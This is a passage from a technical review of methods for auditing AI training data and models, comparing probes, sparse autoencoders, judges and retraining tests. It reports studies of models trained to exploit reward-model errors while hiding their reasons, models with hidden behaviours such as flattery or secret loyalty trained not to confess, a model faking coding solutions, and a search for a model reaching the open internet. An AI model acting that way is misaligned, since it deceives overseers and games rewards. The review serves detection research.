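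Two other approaches try to identify the trait without knowing it beforehand. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for prompts that reveal the effect before anyone trains a student. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for a change in the parameters that all the runs share. They divide the average change by how much it varies between runs:

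û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance of the changes. Suppose four runs move the model by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along a trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 along a direction for coding skill. The averages are 1 and 5, and the variances are 0.01 and 9. Because the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated, the method gives the trait a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and coding 5/9, or about 0.6. The small but consistent change now dominates. Exaggerating it in the model shows people what the trait is. In the researchers' experiments, this recovered the animal preferences, and removing the direction suppressed them with almost no loss of ability. It requires several training runs and does not score records.

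Changing the data may be more practical than screening it. Hadley and Gultepe note that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, and that transfer requires a teacher and student that started from the same parameters. A developer could therefore choose a teacher from another model family. This would not prevent every kind of transfer, because Olmo 3 appears to have absorbed sycophancy from the responses of Qwen models, which belong to a different family, so the trait must have passed in some other way. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly as each student taught the next, so the choice of teacher also affects later generations.

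### What judges do better

A judge can audit a dataset without access to the model's weights. Companies that fine-tune a closed model through its developer's interface usually can't record activations, so a judge or a small classifier may be their only choice.

A judge can also apply a written policy. OLMo 2's preference data, for example, contains crude fiction and mocking poems. A judge can compare each pair with the developer's rules, whereas a direction can't determine whether the developer would want this content. If the rules change, the developer can edit the judge's instructions and run it again. Updating a trait direction would require collecting new contrasting examples and checking that the new direction works.

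Language-model judges give reasons for their verdicts, which helps reviewers of flagged records. A reviewer who reads "the response names a dose that exceeds the safe limit" knows what to check, but a projection of 2.3 doesn't indicate what to look for. The stated reason may not be what produced the verdict, so the reviewer still has to read the record.

The cost of a language-model judge is less of an obstacle for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data. In the OLMo 2 audit, the judge cost more than the probe and reduced harm less at the largest edit size, but at its price per response, judging 100,000 responses would cost about $66. For larger collections, a simple first scan can make a judge affordable by reducing the number of items it reviews. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly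 from tests and training environments, for signs that a model had reached the open internet. A first scan searched for clues such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that it flagged. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts that contained one of the four known incidents.

Judges are weakest on spurious patterns, which a judge that grades one record at a time has no way to notice.

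### Principles in words and sparse features

Language models can also summarise a whole preference dataset. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short list of written principles that would let a language model reproduce the dataset's labels. A language model proposes principles that might explain the labels, an embedding model groups similar ones, and the method keeps one from each group. It then tests these principles on the data and discards those that do poorly. Success is measured by agreement, the percentage of original labels that a language model reproduces when it follows the list.

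The sparse-feature method from *What's In My Human Feedback?* also produces descriptions in words, but it finds the differences before describing them, so it can detect patterns that a language model would not propose. It also estimates each feature's effect on the win rate with length held constant, whereas agreement is a single figure for the whole list.

Agreement with the labels should also be compared with a baseline, because a language model would reproduce many labels without any principles. If it matched 65% of them without the list and 70% with it, the list would account for only five percentage points. The advantage of written principles is that a developer can edit them and give them directly to a judge, for instance to relabel the data under a corrected version. An auditor could use sparse features to find candidate patterns, write the important ones as principles, and test whether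 a judge that follows them reproduces the labels.

### Choosing and combining methods

The best method to try first depends on whether the fault is visible in a single record, is visible only across many records, or varies with the model.

| Fault | Where to start | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | Text search | Comparison by meaning, with a judge for close cases |
| Openly harmful or rule-breaking responses | Trained classifier or judge | Projections, to find similar records that the classifier missed |
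| Ordinary records that weaken refusals | Activation scores with safe and harmful references | A check on length and format |
| Wrong preference labels | Judge with a written policy | Influence functions with trusted pairs |
| Spurious patterns in preference labels | Sparse features | New pairs that differ only in the suspected feature |
| Backdoor examples | Search for repeated phrases | Gradient-based filter |
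| Traits passed through unrelated data | Tests of the model that wrote the data | Base-model probabilities, compared by source |

To check a fine-tuning dataset of 100,000 records for a suspected trait, an auditor could rank all the records by raw projection in under two hours. A judge with a written policy could then read the top 5,000 records and a random 1,000 of the rest, for about $4 at the OLMo 2 price. The random sample is needed to estimate how many faulty records the ranking missed, since the judge wouldn't read the others. If the judge flagged 2% of that sample, about 1,900 faulty records would remain among the other 95,000, and the auditor should lower the cutoff or try another direction.

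People should read the records on which the projection and the judge disagree. A record with a high projection that the judge did not flag may differ only in style, which is harmless, or it may have an effect that isn't visible in its text. Retraining the model once without the records that only the projection flagged, and once without those that only the judge flagged, would show which method had found the cause.

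## How reliable the methods are on large datasets and large models

Most tests of these methods used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and datasets of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of records. Leading developers use far larger models and datasets, and the faults in their data are probably rarer than the ones researchers plant.

### The largest tests so far

The largest preference dataset that anyone has ranked by activations and then tested by retraining appears to be OLMo 2's, which has 378,000 pairs. That experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model in a preference experiment is the 70-billion-parameter one that Goodfire trained on the Tulu 3 data. For supervised fine-tuning, the LARF tests used models of up to 72 billion parameters, but only 10,000 records. Rathi and Radford ran a probe over a whole pretraining corpus, but the probe used the activations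 of a small separate model, and the largest model they trained on the filtered text had 1.8 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning leaves a larger gap because the model writes its own responses during training and a grader rewards some of them, so an auditor has no fixed set of responses to score beforehand. The projection difference would be close to zero on average, because it subtracts the model's own response from a training response that the same model wrote. An auditor could instead compare rewarded and unrewarded responses to the same prompt, as with chosen and rejected responses, but no published audit appears to have tested this. Reinforcement learning can also run for weeks. *Olmo 3* reports that Ai2 extended its best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

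### Two cases from Claude's training

There is little public evidence that developers of leading models audit their data with activations, but two cases come from Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigates this behaviour with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

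When Claude answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. Claude still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced the word "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language Claude was about to use and rarely mentioned others. The researchers suspected that some SFT records paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such records in the training data.

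In the other case, Claude's reasoning on a maths problem consistently reached the correct answer, 24, but the model kept writing 48. The researchers had already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they report that NLAs helped them trace the behaviour to the training data.

At least one leading developer has used activations to find faulty training data. In both cases, someone first noticed odd behaviour, and the descriptions then helped to explain it but did not rank any records. The evidence for the language switching is that the records match the behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a retraining test.

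NLAs would also be impractical for scoring a large dataset. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing one activation from each of a million records would require generating about 500 million tokens. Descriptions can also contain false details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a historical source that the text never mentioned. The researchers put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

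Outsiders can't repeat this work on a closed model, because they lack the training data and checkpoints that Ai2 publishes for Olmo.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a dataset has one million examples, of which 0.1% are bad, and a detector finds 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 bad examples, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. Fewer than 9% of its flags are right. A lower false-alarm rate makes a large difference:

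| False-alarm rate | Bad examples flagged | Good examples flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

Even the top row assumes an unusually good detector. If the scores of good and bad examples follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.998 to find 95% of the bad examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, which would look excellent in most papers, would find only half of them. One with an AUROC of 0.80, which Min and colleagues reached for labels swapped to favour length, would find about 13%.

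Deleting every example flagged in the top row would remove only 1.1% of the data, but swapping the labels of those examples would correct 950 labels and make 9,990 correct labels wrong. Edits that can introduce errors therefore need a second check.

An LLM judge could check all 10,940 flagged examples for about $7, at the price per response in the OLMo 2 audit. If the judge, like the detector, found 95% of bad examples and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, and their errors were independent, about 903 bad examples and 100 good ones would remain, so 90% of the final flags would be right. In practice, their errors probably overlap, because an explicit but acceptable story could mislead both.

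### What scoring and retraining cost

Goodfire's OLMo 2 audit took 12 H100-hours for 378,000 pairs. At that speed, scoring a million pairs with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 32 H100-hours and cost about $80, assuming responses of similar length. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 320 H100-hours, or $800, if computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

Checking the result by retraining takes much more compute than scoring the data. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, a DPO learning-rate sweep took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs for each job, which is at least 1,152 GPU-hours. By the same extrapolation, scoring Dolci's 260,000 pairs with a model of that size would take roughly 38 H100-hours, or about 3% as much. Comparing filtering with random removal requires a training run for each, and repeating each run several times multiplies the compute. Rosser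 and Lee also found that retraining took most of their time and money, even with a small LoRA model and 25,000 documents.

Scoring itself becomes computationally demanding for pretraining data. Running text through a model takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring a full corpus with a model as large as the one in training would add about a third to the computation for pretraining. Using a much smaller model makes scoring practical, but its activations can't show what the larger model would have written.

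### Why planted faults may be easier to find

Researchers often test audit methods on models they have fine-tuned to misbehave, so that they know the right answer. The internals of these models may be unusually easy to interpret. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a narrow task or subject such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the change in activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

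The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the changes in activations still revealed its subject. For the model trained on financial advice, the changes corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments". An investigating agent that used GPT-5 and had access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, with five prompts to put to them. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%.

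Minder and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along the average change with its value from the original model. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their own training data. On ordinary text, two of the three models did better, as one would expect if the change was a harmful side effect.

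Adding 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 about a false fact substantially reduced the trace that fine-tuning left in the model. With 40,000 unrelated documents, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. A before-and-after comparison that works on a narrowly trained model may therefore fail on a general-purpose one.

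In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect. They trained 61 small models, each to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tried to identify the quirk with four methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data to the training data substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two, and made little difference in the other four.

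The two results may be compatible. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the models, especially the small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well as the share of unrelated data grew. This weaker learning may explain part of the lost trace. Szablewski and colleagues avoided it by matching how often the quirk appeared. The studies also used different kinds of data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

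How easily a model could be read with oracles and steering depended heavily on how researchers introduced its quirk. Szablewski and colleagues built one version by modifying part of OLMo 2's real preference data and repeating the original DPO stage, which is closer to how a fault would arise by accident. These models were among the hardest to read. Models that learned a quirk from another model's responses were also hard to read, with an average oracle accuracy of 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for those trained directly. When the researchers regenerated the training data for one quirk with a language model, the new models were generally harder to read, even though they showed the quirk just as often.

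These experiments test whether someone can identify a behaviour from a trained model's activations, rather than whether a score finds the records responsible for it. But the same concern applies to data audits, because many use mixtures in which half the records are bad and all concern one subject. The harm in OLMo 2 and the faults in Dolci arose by accident, so they are better tests.

### What ordinary training data teaches

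Filtering ordinary SFT data had little effect on most behaviours other than refusal, and follow-up experiments by Rosser and Lee suggest why. A model trained only on coding problems still developed, to some degree, every behaviour except refusal, including a tendency to validate people's feelings. Deleting every bold marker from the training documents did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

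They suspect that the model had already learned many of these habits before SFT, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. If so, no ranking of the SFT data could identify a small set of records to remove. Refusal, however, did not increase after training on coding problems alone, but it appeared when the researchers added the quarter of documents that a probe or judge had ranked highest for refusal. These results come from a 1% sample of the data and a LoRA model, and a model might learn some of the behaviours more directly in full training.

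The amount of text on a subject is also a poor guide to its effect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for behaviours by examining how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the directions found in the parameters concerned politics. Three directions concerned Midjourney, an image generator that appeared in only about 0.1% of the data. Either the political content changed the model very little or the method missed the change.

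### Whether internals help auditors

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well researchers can discover a hidden fault in a trained model. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 fictional errors in reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide its reasons. Four teams who did not know about this training had to work out what was wrong with the model.

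The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access, failed. The best team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the SAE features that it activated, and found one linked to training documents about reward-model errors.

Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, worked equally well. The SAE did better when they started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate. Searching with that recipe returned other recipes, but some of the SAE features active on it were about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off changed whether the model added the chocolate. This is promising for data audits, but the training data contained documents that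 explicitly described the fault, and real data might not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent instead of teams. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But when the agent could search the pretraining corpus, which contained the documents about reward-model errors, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents did worse when they could also search the SFT and reinforcement learning data, because they tended to assume that the fault came from there. An auditor who checks only the latest training stage could make the same mistake.

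In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

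| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Simulating the user, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models with the stronger training against confession.

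Sometimes the agent failed to interpret useful internal evidence. For a model that faked solutions to impossible coding tasks, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Haiku 4.5, and the much stronger models now available might do better. AuditBench shows that generating many varied prompts is a good way to discover a hidden behaviour. However, the agents could not search the training data, so it doesn't test which method best finds the records that caused the behaviour.

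### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

SAEs did poorly in several of these comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs helped little on any type of model, although in one case they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main results because SAEs provided so little valid signal.

The texts used to train the SAE may explain much of the difference from Marks and colleagues' success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe earlier Anthropic work in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about reward-model errors. An SAE is unlikely to have a clear feature for something rare in its training data. This problem is easier to solve in a data audit, because the auditor has the dataset and can train the SAE on it.

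A probe is usually the better choice for a named fault. It needs only labelled examples, takes little compute to run, and can combine everything in the activation that separates examples with the fault from those without it. SAEs are mainly useful for searching for faults that nobody has named, as with the odd fan fiction in Dolci. Once an auditor has used an SAE to identify a possible fault, they can build a probe for it and use the probe to rank the data.

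### Layers, checkpoints, seeds and judges

Whether an audit works can depend on the choice of layer. In the model with hidden objectives, the output of an NLA just before the middle layer mentioned reward-model errors. The output of one two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual habits but not the reward-model errors. If many layers are tried, a direction that works at only one may have worked by chance, so it is useful to test neighbouring layers too.

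Directions in a model's activations change as training continues, as the persona vectors in Olmo 3 did, so an auditor should recompute them for each new checkpoint. Recomputing them takes little effort compared with retraining on the wrong data.

The order of the training data seems to matter less. Szablewski and colleagues retrained one family of models with two more random orders, and almost all of the scores stayed close to the originals. However, those models were already hard to read, so their scores had less room to vary. Changing the base model from OLMo 2 to Gemma 3 sometimes changed which training methods produced the most readable models, so a result from one base model may not hold for another.

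Nearly all of these studies rely on language models to grade the results. Minder and colleagues regraded their agents' answers with two other models and found no clear difference between graders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the existing grader in their agent experiment gave too little credit to evidence from model internals, so they revised its instructions and checked it against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The revision was reasonable, but it shows that a grader's instructions can favour one kind of method over another.

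### What a convincing audit should report

Before changing a dataset because of an audit, a developer should look for the following:

- A comparison with random removal of the same number of records. On the financial advice mixture, influence functions reduced misalignment to 12.2% and random removal to 13.9%. Each figure comes from 800 answers, so sampling error alone could explain the gap.
- Several training runs with different random seeds, for both the filtered and the random versions. Sampling more answers from one model can't show how much the result would vary between runs.
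- Test prompts that played no part in building the direction, choosing the layer or setting the cutoff, along with related behaviours that the auditor did not target.
- Checks of general ability and unrelated behaviour. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, one probe seemed to remove references to ethical theories, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the untrained one on every other behaviour too.
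- The number of false alarms at a realistic fault rate, with human checks of both flagged and unflagged records.
- The effect on behaviour as well as the share of bad records found. In the financial advice test, influence functions found 70.8% of the bad records and an activation score found 67.6%, but removing the records with the highest activation scores reduced misalignment much further, to 6.1%.
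- For planted faults, how the researchers introduced the fault and how strongly the model showed it. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing several training methods and base models, with the strength of the behaviour matched between them.
- Agreement between the judge model and people on a sample of answers, and results from a second judge if the first also helped to select the data.
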